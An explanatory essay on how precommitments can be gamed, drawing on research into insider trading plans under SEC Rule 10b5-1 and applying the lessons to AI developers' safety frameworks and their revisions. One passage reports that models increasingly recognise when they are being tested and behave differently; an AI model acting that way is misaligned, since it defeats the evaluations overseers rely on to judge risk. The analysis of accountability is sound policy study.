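# How Precommitment Schemes Are Gamed, and What That Means for AI Safety Commitments

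## What a precommitment is and how it turns into an option

A precommitment is a decision fixed in advance so that later information or temptation cannot change it. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Savers precommit when they lock money away until they retire, and company executives do so when they give a broker written instructions, months in advance, to sell their shares. AI developers do it when they publish, before a model exists, which dangerous abilities would make them hold it back.

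The political theorist Jon Elster has written about self-binding since the 1970s. As the philosopher Verbeek states Elster's definition, a person commits herself when she does something now that removes some of her later options and adds none. A promise that leaves every option open is therefore not a precommitment, however sincere or solemn it is. This definition is a little strict for practical use, since many real arrangements make an option harder to take instead of removing it. But it directs attention to what the maker can no longer do, or can no longer do easily.

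*Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) distinguishes the reasons for precommitting from the devices used to do it. The most familiar reason for limiting one's own options is temptation. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional view that people precommit while calm to prevent a decision they might later make under strong emotion or desire.

People also bind themselves in order to be believed. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing that he won't go higher is useless, because the seller knows he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so his refusal is credible. The seller can take $16,000 or lose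 the sale. But Schelling also notes that the seller can undo the commitment by finding the third party and offering a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

Executives also use precommitment to prove that something they learned later played no part in their actions. US law forbids them to trade on inside information, meaning material facts about the company that the public does not yet have. But executives nearly always have some, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, doubted that anyone can set such knowledge aside when deciding to trade. In 2000 it introduced Rule 10b5-1, which gives an executive a defence against insider-trading charges if she writes down a trading plan while she has no inside information, because she made the decision before she had the knowledge. *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) describes a gap in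 the original rule. She could modify the plan only while she had no inside information, but she could cancel it at any time, whatever she knew.

### The drug-trial example

Larcker and colleagues illustrate the gap with a drug trial. In a version with round numbers, an executive's shares trade at $100, and her company is about to publish trial results that will move the price to $130 or $70 with equal chance. Under her plan, a broker is due to sell shares the day before publication. She learns the result a few days before the sale.

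If the plan binds her, she gets $100 whatever the result. If she can cancel, she lets the sale go ahead when the news is bad and collects $100 for a share that is about to fall to $70. If the news is good, she cancels, waits for the announcement and sells at $130.

| Trial result | Binding plan | Plan she may cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (share falls to $70) | $100 | $100 |
| Good (share rises to $130) | $100 | $130 |
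| Average | $100 | $115 |

The right to cancel is therefore worth $15 a share. If she had no plan and waited for the news, she would also average $100, so the extra $15 comes entirely from choosing after she knows.

In finance an option is a right to trade on set terms without any duty to do so, and a plan she can cancel is one. Its value has a general form. Let *A* be what the promised action brings, *B* what the alternative brings, and E the average over everything that might happen. Then:

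value of the option = E[max(*A*, *B*)] − E[*A*]

The option's value is the expected value of the better of the two actions, minus the expected value of the promised one. It can never be negative, and it is zero only when the alternative never beats the promise. It grows with the stakes. If the news could move the share price by only $10 either way, the right to cancel would be worth $5. The value also depends on how much she knows. If she has only a hint about the result, and the hint is right three times in four, then the average price after a favourable hint is $115 once the news is out. Cancelling then gains her $15, and because the hint is favourable half the time, the option is worth $7.50. A penalty for backing out also lowers the value. If she must pay $10 for each share she withholds, the right to cancel is worth $10, and if she must pay $30, it is worth nothing.

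Her gain comes at the buyer's expense. Under the binding plan, whoever buys her share at $100 gets a fair bet, since it will be worth $130 or $70 with equal chance. Under the other plan, she sells before the news only when the news is bad, so the buyer always overpays by $30. This happens half the time, so the average loss is $15 per plan. Every sale that goes through was still planned in advance, so the record looks clean.

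The freedom to change one's mind is valuable, but it becomes a problem when other people give something in return for a promise not to. The executive gets her legal defence on the ground that the plan binds her, even though she gets the $15 by being free to back out of it.

### Five ways to exploit a commitment

Cancellation is the simplest way to turn a promise into an option, but it has several substitutes.

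- *Selective timing* is starting a commitment, or releasing the news around it, at the moment that favours its maker. An executive signs her plan in the week when the trial's doctors begin to sound worried.
- *Cancellation* is dropping a commitment after learning whether keeping it pays, as the executive does on good news.
- *Overlapping commitments* are several commitments held at once, of which the maker carries out only the favourable ones. The executive sets up one plan to sell before the announcement and another to sell after it, and lets only one of them run.
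- *Amendment* is rewriting the terms while the commitment is in force. A man who has sworn off drink until the weekend decides on Thursday that the weekend has begun.
- *Control of the surrounding information* is deciding what outsiders learn about the commitment and about the facts on which it depends. A restaurant owner who has promised to close if he fails a hygiene check chooses which of his two kitchens the inspector sees.

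Blocking one of these methods may just lead people to use another. An executive who cannot cancel a sale may still be able to hold back bad news until the day after it, even if her plan binds her completely.

A promise can also be amended without changing its wording. Schelling describes what he calls casuistry, which is finding a reading of the old promise under which the new behaviour complies. Vague terms make this easier. He recalls that in 1950 the agency running the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe, declared that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the others. Because it had never fixed the base figures, nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, which made the declaration hard to believe.

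### What AI developers promise

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Most of the law's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

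These companies test their models with evaluations, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as systematic assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. An evaluation might be a set of difficult virology questions or a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to get past the defences of a practice computer system and find hidden information.

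A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The level of capability that triggers a safeguard is called a capability threshold. Much of a typical framework therefore consists of if-then commitments. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor that use in real time.

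Sometimes the sequence runs as promised. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper on how developers' thresholds differ, describes a case from April 2026 in which OpenAI evaluated its model GPT-5.5, classified it as "High" under its own framework, introduced safeguards for its deployment, opened a Trusted Access programme and published the results against criteria it had set beforehand. That same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts at a demanding cyberattack exercise, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview would also have counted as High by OpenAI's definition, but the two companies responded differently because each followed its own rules.

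A framework looks like a precommitment because the developer writes it before knowing which models will reach its thresholds or what holding one back will cost. But the developer can also rewrite the framework later, and that right is an option. It is worth nothing if no model ever reaches a threshold, because keeping the promise then costs nothing. Once a model does reach one, keeping the promise may mean months of delay while competitors sell, and the formula gives a high value to the right to rewrite.

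Developers have kept the freedom to revise their commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. All twelve provide for their own revision, but only eight include conditions for halting the development of a model.

The comparison with share sales is limited, because a share price is the same whoever reads it, while whether a model could "meaningfully" help a novice is a judgement that the developer usually makes. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, that frameworks rarely set explicit numerical limits on risk, and that outside checks on compliance remain scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies by a group that campaigns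 on AI risk, similarly criticises the frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. These gaps closely resemble the Marshall Plan agency's missing base figures.

An older doubt is whether such promises bind at all. Elster once treated constitutions as collective self-binding but later largely gave up that view, influenced by the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had remarked that political actors only ever tie other people's hands, never their own. Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier position. Ulysses stayed bound to the mast because his crew could not hear him order his release. A developer that writes, interprets and amends its own framework has no such constraint unless somebody outside the company supplies one.

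### Gaming, breaking and revising

Gaming a precommitment means escaping the promise while keeping the credit for having made it, so not every departure from a promise is gaming. A developer that announces it will release a model its framework forbids has broken its promise openly, and it faces damage to its reputation or legal consequences. An executive who cancels her share sale because she no longer needs the money has changed her plan for a reason unrelated to the trial.

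A useful test is whether the maker of a commitment would have made the same change if the news had gone the other way. The executive who no longer needs the money would have cancelled on bad news too. Likewise, a developer that replaces a test because every new model gets full marks would presumably do so whether or not the new test was easier to pass. Outsiders have difficulty applying this test because they see only the change, not what the maker would have done if the news had been different.

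The available evidence on AI frameworks is only suggestive. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers described the changes as "moving the goalposts". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Where developers published an account of the revision, it omitted 70% of these weakenings or described them too vaguely for a reader to learn of them, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

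Weakening alone doesn't establish gaming. The first frameworks dealt with models that did not yet exist, and some early promises may have been unworkable, so honest revisions would also mostly weaken them. This doesn't explain as well why change notes omit weakened commitments more often than other changes, since a developer with a good reason for loosening a rule would benefit from stating it. Zhu declines to infer intent, however, and suggests that the people who write the change notes may simply be champions of the new measures. The exact percentages also deserve some caution, because language models did the first coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only human coder.

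With share sales, outsiders can learn more about why executives cancel their plans, because there are thousands of plans and a market price to judge them by. Share prices would tend to rise after the cancellations if executives cancelled because they knew good news was coming, but would not move unusually if they cancelled only for private reasons.

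## Prearranged share sales from 2000 to 2022: evidence that insiders chose when to start and stop

Before 2000, US courts disagreed about what counted as trading on inside information. The Supreme Court had read the law as forbidding trades made "on the basis of" such information, and accused executives often answered that they knew the news but had sold for an unrelated reason. *Insider Abstention and Rule 10b5-1 Plans* (Rosenfeld, 2023) describes how three federal appeals courts treated this defence. The Second Circuit held that knowingly possessing the information was enough for liability. The Eleventh Circuit required proof that the executive had used it, though it treated possession as strong evidence of use. The Ninth Circuit required proof of use in criminal cases.

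Rule 10b5-1 settled the question against the executives by adopting an "awareness" test. Under this test, a person trades on the basis of inside information if she is aware of it when she buys or sells, whatever her reasons. On its own, the test would have stopped senior executives from trading for much of the year. The defence for trading plans avoided that by applying the test on the day the executive commits to a sale instead of the day it takes place.

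The defence also required the executive to sign a binding contract, instruct someone else to trade for her or adopt a written plan. The arrangement had to set the amount, price and date of the trades, give a formula for working them out, or leave her no later influence over them. The trades had to follow the arrangement exactly, and she had to enter into it in good faith and not as part of a scheme to get round the insider-trading rules.

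Nothing required executives to wait between signing a plan and selling under it, to plan more than one sale, or to tell the public that the plan existed. Larcker and colleagues found that in 1% of plans, trading began on the day of adoption, and asked in what sense anyone had planned those trades in advance. The best records were the Form 144 notices that insiders file when they sell restricted shares, which usually come straight from the company and carry limits on resale. Between 2016 and 2019, insiders filed 99% of these notices by mail. The SEC kept the paper copies in a reading room for 90 days, then destroyed them.

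### Why insiders could lawfully cancel

US law treats insider trading as a kind of fraud. The main provisions against it, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, cover only fraud "in connection with the purchase or sale" of a security. An executive who cancels a planned sale hasn't bought or sold anything, so these provisions don't apply to her, even if inside information was her only reason for cancelling. SEC staff took this position when the SEC introduced Rule 10b5-1, the rule on prearranged trades. They cited the Supreme Court's 1975 decision in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores*, which held that only people who had bought or sold securities could bring private suits under Section 10(b).

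The same gap exists outside trading plans. An executive who intends to sell but keeps her shares because she hears of a coming breakthrough has profited from inside information without breaking the law. Legal scholars call this insider abstention, and many have considered it impossible to police because nobody can prove that she had intended to sell. Rosenfeld points out that a trading plan provides that proof, since it records the intention in writing and is held by a broker. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, said in 2021 that the freedom to cancel a plan while holding inside information seemed "upside down", because cancelling could matter as much economically as trading.

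Cancelling carried some risk. According to the staff's guidance, an executive who cancelled lost the defence for later trades under the plan. She might also lose it for earlier ones, because cancelling cast doubt on whether she had adopted the plan in good faith. Law firms therefore advised clients against cancelling, though they said it was legal. But losing a defence is much less serious than committing an offence, and an executive whose plan contained only one sale had no earlier trades at risk.

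Rosenfeld argues that the government could pursue cancellations under other statutes. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 covers fraud in the "offer or sale" of securities, and the Act defines an offer to include every attempt to dispose of a security for value. Instructing a broker to sell 10,000 shares in March would plausibly count as an offer, even if the sale never took place. Section 17(a) doesn't cover plans to buy shares, but most plans are to sell. The federal mail and wire fraud statutes, which prosecutors increasingly use in insider-trading cases, do not require any connection to a trade.

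It is hard to say whom the executive defrauded, since a buyer who never received the shares did not overpay for them. In other insider-trading cases, courts have accepted that the victim can be the owner of the information, usually a company, instead of the person on the other side of the trade. It is less clear whether they would accept this for a trade that never happened.

### Sales before bad news

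Researchers can't observe what an executive knew when she signed her plan, so they look at how the share price moved after she sold. They measure the abnormal return, which is the difference between a share's return and that of a benchmark such as the market or its industry. If executives sold without inside information, abnormal returns after their sales should average about zero. Persistently negative abnormal returns suggest that they sold before the price fell. Cancellation alone can produce this pattern, because sales cancelled before good news never appear in the record.

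*SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (Jagolinzer, 2009) found evidence that insiders chose when to start and stop their plans. Sales tended to follow good company performance and precede bad performance, and insiders with plans did better than colleagues without them. A substantial share of plans began when bad news was pending, and early terminations tended to come before performance improved. A 2007 version of the paper estimated an abnormal fall in share prices of about 6% in the six months after plan sales. In March 2007, the SEC's head of enforcement cited a figure of nearly 6% and said the agency was looking at the matter "hard".

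Jagolinzer had to rely on plans that insiders or their companies had chosen to disclose. Larcker and colleagues had better data because they bought digitised copies of the paper notices. These gave them the adoption dates of 20,595 plans, under which 10,123 executives sold $105.3 billion of shares between January 2016 and May 2020. The median wait between adopting a plan and first selling under it was 76 days, but the first sale came within 30 days for 14% of plans and within 60 days for 39%.

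The researchers then compared each share's performance with its industry's over the six months after the sale. They identified three warning signs: a short wait between adopting the plan and the first trade, a plan with only one trade, and a first trade before the company announced earnings for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan.

| Type of plan | Average return relative to industry over six months |
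|---|---|
| First trade within 30 days | −2.5% |
| First trade after 30 to 60 days | −1.5% |
| First trade after more than 60 days | No sign of loss avoidance |
| Single trade, short wait | About −4% |
| Several trades, first within 30 days | About −1% |
| First trade before that quarter's earnings announcement | −2% to −3% |

A long wait between signing a plan and selling stops an executive who signs because she already expects bad news, since she has to sell before the news comes out. It doesn't stop one who relies on cancelling, because she can decide the day before the sale. The losses disappear when the wait is longer than 60 days, which suggests that in most plans the advantage came from choosing when to start.

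Single-trade plans, which made up 49% of the sample, are an exception. Their sales preceded falls in share price however long the wait. This is what one would expect if some executives were cancelling their plans, especially since they had no earlier trades under those plans that could lose legal protection. However, Larcker and colleagues do not test this explanation, and a cancelled single-trade plan would leave no sale for them to count.

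The pattern also appears in other samples. *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading* (2025) linked 158,000 executive sales to plan adoption dates and found substantial abnormal returns before the 2022 reform, both for single-trade plans and for sales soon after adoption. *Investor Attention, Textual Style, and Insider Trading Plans* (Baeza, 2022) extended the analysis back to 2003. Share prices fell abnormally after single-trade plans for almost every length of wait between adoption and sale, and fell most when the wait was under 30 days. In several cases, the insider adopted and completed a plan on the same day.

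### Whether limit orders explain the pattern

However, Sen (2008), in *Are Pre-planned Insider Sales Strategically Timed?*, found no evidence that insiders were beating the market. Sen identified about 53,000 plan sales from the footnotes of insiders' trade reports from January 2003 to June 2006. In the 90 days after these sales, the shares beat the market by 0.72%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Returns after plan sales did not differ from returns after other sales.

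Sen attributes the earlier findings to limit orders, which are instructions to sell only if the price reaches a set level. Limit orders are common in trading plans, so sales tend to follow a price rise even if insiders have no private information. In Sen's data, the shares had beaten the market by about 11% over the 90 days before a plan sale, but this is poor evidence of selective timing because limit orders tend to produce the same pattern.

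Limit orders can also make share prices appear to fall after sales if a researcher averages the results within each company before averaging across companies. Suppose that executives at many companies each tell a broker to sell one block of shares at $110 and another at $120. A share that reaches $110 is then equally likely to fall to $100 or rise to $120. If it falls, there is one sale, and the price drops by $10 afterwards. If it rises, there are two sales. The price gains $10 after the first and, on average, doesn't change after the second, so the company's average is a gain of $5. Averaging the $10 loss with the $5 gain gives an apparent loss of $2.50 after sales, although the price was always equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount. If the researcher counts each sale equally instead, the gains and losses cancel out.

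Baeza reports that Jagolinzer answered this objection in the final version of his paper by weighting every observation equally, and that his results did not change. Sen's criticism also does not easily explain the results from Larcker and colleagues, who look at the first trade of each plan and find the largest falls for plans with only one trade, where there is no second sale to distort the average. The criticism is a good reason to ignore price rises before sales, but it does not explain why short waits and single trades should predict falls afterwards.

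Mavruk and Seyhun (2016), in *Do SEC's 10b5-1 Safe Harbor Rules Need to Be Rewritten?*, used a method that reduces the bias Sen identified. They treated all the shares insiders had recently traded as a single portfolio and measured its daily return, instead of averaging returns after each sale. Their data covered 1.53 million insider transactions from 2003 to 2013, about 275,000 of them under plans. They concluded that plans prevented some informed trading, but on average insiders still appeared to use inside information.

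First trades under plans were abnormally profitable, which again suggests that some insiders already had information when they signed. Trades at irregular intervals or in irregular amounts were also more profitable than regular ones. An executive who only wanted to diversify could sell the same number of shares every month. Repeatedly cancelling, modifying or replacing plans would produce irregular trades, though Mavruk and Seyhun could not see the plans themselves.

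They also argue that executives can use limit orders to exploit inside information. Suppose a share trades at $100 and an executive's plan sells nothing until the price exceeds $125, then sells rapidly. This would suit someone who knows that the company's prospects justify a price of no more than about $120, because she would sell only when the shares were overpriced. A plan that sells only if the price drops well below $100 would suit someone who fears a lasting decline. In both cases, the executive uses her information to set the formula at the start, so she doesn't need to change the plan later.

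### Plan sales compared with other sales

Even if executives game their plans, they might behave worse without them. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023), in *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?*, examined 13,930 sales by 1,629 chief executives from 2013 to 2020, 8,554 of them under plans. In the 40 trading days after a sale, the shares fell by 2.28% relative to what the market's movements would predict if the sale was outside a plan, and by 1.02% if it was under one. Plans were therefore associated with less opportunism, though some remained.

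The difference between plan sales and other sales remained when Fich and colleagues matched them by similar executives at similar companies. This suggests that it did not arise only because cautious executives, who would have behaved better anyway, chose plans. Some unlabelled sales may also have been plan sales, since executives could decide whether to mention the plan in their main trade reports, but the result was much the same for restricted shares, where they had to disclose it.

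The advantage of plan sales shrank when executives had more money at stake. Fich and colleagues found that, among the quarter of sales that were largest relative to the chief executive's wealth in the company, shares fell by 2.94% after plan sales and 2.92% after other sales. Shares fell further after these large plan sales than after other plan sales, but the difference would have saved a chief executive only about $39,400 on a sale of average size, or 0.65% of median annual pay.

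The same study tested whether the dates of plan sales could be random. It shifted all the sales by 1 to 126 trading days in each direction and, for each shift, added the average price rise before the sale to the average fall after it. Only two of the 252 shifts gave a larger total than the real dates. The total is weaker evidence than the fall alone, because it includes the rise before the sale, which limit orders would produce anyway.

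Baeza reached the opposite conclusion about plans in general. In a sample of about 101,000 sales from 2003 to 2020, abnormal returns over the next 90 days were 0.96 percentage points lower after plan sales than after other sales. The samples differ, since Fich and colleagues studied only chief executives, while Baeza included other insiders at a subset of companies. Whether plan users avoid more losses than other sellers remains unsettled, but there is much more agreement that sales under single-trade plans with short waits are followed by low abnormal returns.

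### Sales that never happened

A cancelled sale is harder to study because it leaves no trade. Fich and colleagues looked for gaps in the records of chief executives who sold at regular intervals. If an executive had sold every quarter for years and then missed one, probably either she had cancelled the sale or a limit order had blocked it. Shares fell by an average of 1.32% in the 20 trading days before the missing date and rose by an average of 1.61% in the 20 days after it. A limit order could easily explain the fall, since it blocks a sale when the price drops too low, but it less easily explains the recovery.

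Insiders also file notices when they propose to sell restricted shares, but these notices do not oblige them to sell. *How Insiders' Decision to Retain Shares Offers Valuable Information*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by the finance professor Gabriel Voelcker, describes his analysis of more than 100,000 notices filed from 2008 to 2019. Insiders never completed 16.2% of the proposed sales. When they kept the shares, the share price did 0.33 percentage points better over the next month than when they sold.

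The difference is small, and people have many ordinary reasons for not selling. But Voelcker found that the effect came mainly from senior insiders such as chief executives and board members. Lower-ranking insiders presumably change their minds about selling for personal reasons just as often, but their decisions did not predict returns. The difference rose to 0.50 points when an insider broke from a routine selling schedule.

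Investors would have trouble protecting themselves by predicting which sales insiders will abandon. Neupane (2026), in *The Information Dynamics of Insider Intent*, found that a range of machine-learning models trained on public filings could not reliably distinguish abandoned sales from those that went ahead. The price effects were again small, at about 0.14% for large companies.

A low completion rate is weak evidence of gaming by itself. Baeza collected 595 plans in which companies had publicly announced how many shares an insider would sell. Only 24% ended with exactly that number sold, and 53% produced no sales. But most of the announcements mentioned minimum prices, and in some cases the share price may never have reached the minimum. In 2009, after the financial crisis had pushed share prices down, just 7.9% of plans ended with the announced number sold. Baeza may also have failed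 to match some sales with the right plan.

Baeza found no significant overall difference between returns after completed plans and returns after the others. If insiders had been dropping sales because they expected good news, returns should have been worse after the completed plans. The completed plans also had shorter waits, fewer trades and larger trades, all of which other studies associate with gaming. An executive who signs a plan because she expects bad news has a strong reason to carry it out exactly.

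There is little sign that insiders kept replacing plans until one paid off. *The rule 10b5-1 loophole*, which examined cancellation at 81 Nasdaq companies from 2004 to 2006, found above-market profits from trading plans but no apparent pattern of insiders continually creating new ones. However, few plans were public, so overlapping plans would have been difficult to detect.

### Changing the news instead of the plan

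A plan can also make it safer for an executive to hold back bad news until after her sale. Sen observes that because the executive chose the date long before, she is less likely to be accused of timing the trade.

She can also use reported profits. Part of any company's profit is accruals, amounts it has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash. They depend on judgement, for example about how many customers will pay their bills. Fich and colleagues found that accruals grew faster in the quarter of a plan sale and the three quarters before it than around other sales. The difference was larger when the chief executive had more at stake.

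The study's interpretation is that executives who have less freedom over when to sell make more use of their freedom over what to report. Growth could also explain some of the result, because growing companies tend to have growing accruals and plan users were more often at companies with strong growth prospects. The study estimated the discretionary part of accruals in two ways to deal with such problems, but these estimates are never exact. The earlier studies in Baeza's review disagree somewhat. Shon and Veliotis found that companies were 31% more likely to meet or beat earnings expectations in quarters before plan sales, while Lee found no evidence that insiders were managing earnings.

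The timing of earnings announcements fits the suspicious interpretation better. Of the plan sales with the most at stake, 56% came before a disappointing earnings announcement, compared with 49% of other plan sales. Stronger corporate governance was associated with less opportunism in sales outside plans, but the governance measures that Fich and colleagues examined did not restrain chief executives making large sales within plans.

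### What returns can prove about one executive

Larcker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't conclude from returns that any particular trade was improper. An average fall of 2.5% could mean that every executive had a slight advantage, or that one in ten avoided a 25% fall while the other nine sold innocently and gained nothing. Individual share prices also move by far more than 2.5% in six months for reasons unrelated to the executive.

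Prosecutors therefore need evidence of what a person knew and when. In September 2022, the SEC settled a case against the chief executive and the former president of Cheetah Mobile, a Chinese technology company, who had sold shares under a plan before the company announced bad news. The SEC found that they already knew the news when they adopted the plan. The charges against Terren Peizer, chairman of the US healthcare company Ontrak, also concerned what he knew when he adopted his plans.

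Returns are more useful for judging rules than for identifying which executives cheated. A regulator deciding whether to require a 60-day wait can check whether sales after short waits do suspiciously well as a group. But the regulator can't tell from this comparison how the same executives would behave under a new rule, because those who chose to wait 60 days may be more honest than those who would wait only if required to.

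### Whether a cancellable plan is better than none

Banning cancellation could lead executives to schedule fewer sales or abandon plans altogether. *Cancellable Insider Trading Plans* (Lenkey, 2019) models how an insider chooses a plan before she receives private information, knowing she can cancel it afterwards. Her best plan balances spreading her wealth beyond her own company against profiting from the option to cancel.

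Outside investors face adverse selection, the risk of dealing with someone who knows more than they do. An insider without a plan can use private information to choose both when to sell and how much. If she has a plan, cancelling only lets her reduce the sales she has already scheduled. Lenkey finds that the rule reduces adverse selection and also insures the insider against bad outcomes. Both she and the outsiders are generally better off with cancellable plans than with no such rule, if the gap in what they know is large enough.

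Banning cancellation improves outcomes further under a wide range of the model's assumptions, but not all of them. The case for a ban is therefore fairly strong, though it depends partly on how many executives would keep using plans they couldn't cancel. The 2022 amendments did not test a ban, because they added a mandatory waiting period and new disclosure requirements but still let insiders cancel.

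## The 2022 rewrite of the trading-plan rule and what insiders did next

In late 2020, executives at several companies developing COVID-19 vaccines made well-timed sales under trading plans, and the business press reported them. *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) describes how pressure for reform then grew. In June 2021, Gensler said the SEC was considering limits on cancelling plans and a wait of four to six months between adopting a plan and trading under it. A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* estimated that insiders who sold within 60 days of adopting a plan had made $500 million more than if they had waited three months.

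The SEC adopted a milder reform in December 2022. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the vote was unanimous and this was the first revision of the rule since 2000. The SEC's release, *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022), names two practices that had caused public concern: selective cancellation among overlapping plans, and trading soon after adoption. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had asked for "meaningful guardrails" around cancellation as well as adoption, but the final rule does not limit cancellation.

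### What each amendment blocks

The main change is a cooling-off period. Directors and officers must now wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before they trade under it. They must also wait until two business days after the company files its quarterly or annual report for the quarter in which they adopted the plan, but never more than 120 days in total. Other insiders wait 30 days. In the drug-trial example, an executive who signs her plan when the trial's doctors begin to sound worried can no longer sell before results that are due within three months.

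The condition about the company's report matters mainly for plans signed early in a quarter. If an executive signs a plan on 5 January, the 90 days end on 5 April, when the quarter is over but investors usually don't yet know its results. Without this condition, the executive could sell then.

A change to the amount, price or timing of the planned trades now counts as ending the old plan and adopting a new one, so the waiting period starts again. Otherwise, an executive could adopt a plan a year ahead, then move the sale from June to the following week after hearing bad news. The original rule already banned informed changes, but enforcing that ban required proof of what she knew, which the waiting period does not.

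When they adopt a plan, directors and officers must also certify in writing that they have no inside information and are acting in good faith. The rule already required both, so the certification adds little of substance, but an executive who has signed it will find it harder to argue later that she never considered the question.

The amendments prohibit overlapping plans, so an executive can no longer pick the better of two. They also limit her to one single-trade plan in any 12 months, which is a weak restriction on someone who only wants to sell once a year. Larcker and colleagues had found that share prices fell after sales under single-trade plans no matter how long the executive waited to sell, so the cooling-off period may not deal with these plans either.

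The original rule required executives to act in good faith only when they entered into a plan. They must now do so for as long as the plan runs, which covers executives who leave the plan unchanged but delay bad news. This amendment is probably the hardest to enforce, because companies have many legitimate reasons for choosing when to publish something.

The remaining amendments concern disclosure. Companies must state in their quarterly and annual reports when directors and officers have adopted, modified or terminated plans, and must separately list stock options that they grant close to important announcements. Insiders must tick a box on Form 4, the report due within two business days of a trade, if they sold under a plan. They must also report gifts of shares on this form.

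### Sales under plans after the reform

The cooling-off period changed behaviour almost immediately. Kim and colleagues examined 174,634 sales by directors and officers from 2021 to 2024, about half of them under plans. Among plan sales with a known adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% before April 2023 to 1.7% afterwards. Most of the executives who would previously have sold sooner now sold 90 to 120 days after adopting a plan.

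The true drop in quick sales may have been larger. Before the reform, executives could leave the adoption date out of their trade reports, and those who sold quickly had a reason to omit it. Some of the remaining quick sales came from older plans that were exempt from the new rule. In several hundred other cases, the executive didn't wait long enough and would have had no legal defence. On average, share prices did not fall significantly after these sales.

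Before the reform, share prices tended to rise until a plan sale and fall after it. After the reform, they stayed flat or rose slightly. Plan sales also became 3.4 percentage points less common before disappointing earnings announcements.

The stock market could explain part of this. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by about 25% between January and October 2022, while prices rose strongly for most of the period after the reform. Kim and colleagues also compared the change in returns after plan sales with the change after sales outside plans, because the market affected both. They repeated the comparison with different benchmarks and periods. In the table, a positive number means that shares did better after executives sold them, so the executives avoided smaller losses.

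| Comparison | Change after plan sales, 30 days | Change after plan sales, 180 days | Change relative to other sales, 30 days | Change relative to other sales, 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024, main benchmark | +1.9 points | +6.3 points | +1.2 points | +3.9 points |
| 2021–2024, two other benchmarks | +1.8 to +1.9 | +6.3 to +6.9 | +0.9 to +1.3 | +3.6 to +4.3 |
| Without the 2022 market fall | +1.9 | +7.1 | +1.5 | +5.3 |
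| 2006–2024 | +0.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 (could be chance) |

The results change little with a different benchmark or when the market fall of 2022 is left out, but they are much weaker when the comparison goes back to 2006. Relative to other sales, the improvement over 180 days and the reduction in sales before disappointing earnings both almost disappear. Plan sales looked worse than other sales in the two years just before the reform, but somewhat better over the longer period before it. Using only those two years as the baseline may therefore exaggerate what the reform achieved.

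Investors might also have reacted less to plan sales once they trusted the rule more, which would raise returns even if executives knew as much as before. To check this, Kim and colleagues measured how strongly buying and selling moved the share price on the day of the sale, before the public learned of it. This effect shrank for plan sales, as expected if sellers had less private information. But the measure covers all trading in the share that day, so general market conditions also affect it.

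The cooling-off period alone can't explain such a large improvement in returns. The share of plan sales within 90 days of adoption fell by about 29 percentage points. For this to raise the average 180-day return by 3.9 points, returns after short-wait sales would have to be about 13 points lower than returns after the sales that replaced them. Larcker and colleagues found falls of only 1.5% to 2.5% in the six months after such sales. In their records, a larger share of sales, 58%, came within 90 days, but even that share would require a gap of about 7 points.

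### Executives who stopped using plans

Trading plans are voluntary, so an executive who dislikes the new conditions can sell without one. The American Bar Association had warned the SEC that a long wait would push people with legitimate reasons to sell, such as an unexpected need for cash, towards other ways of selling. China, by contrast, requires all insiders to announce their sales in advance and then wait 15 days.

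The share of insider sales made under plans fell only from 52.5% to 50.3%. Kim and colleagues think the real decline was somewhat larger, because some insiders did not mention using a plan before the reform. The decline was concentrated among people who had previously sold within 90 days of adopting a plan. Their use of plans fell by 8.6 percentage points more than that of other insiders. They made far fewer sales under plans and about as many outside them as before, which suggests that they mostly sold less rather than moving their sales outside plans.

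Some of these insiders still seem to have timed their sales outside plans well. In the 30 days after those sales, returns on their shares worsened by 2.3 points relative to returns for insiders who had never sold soon after adopting a plan. The reform therefore restrained these insiders less when they traded outside its conditions.

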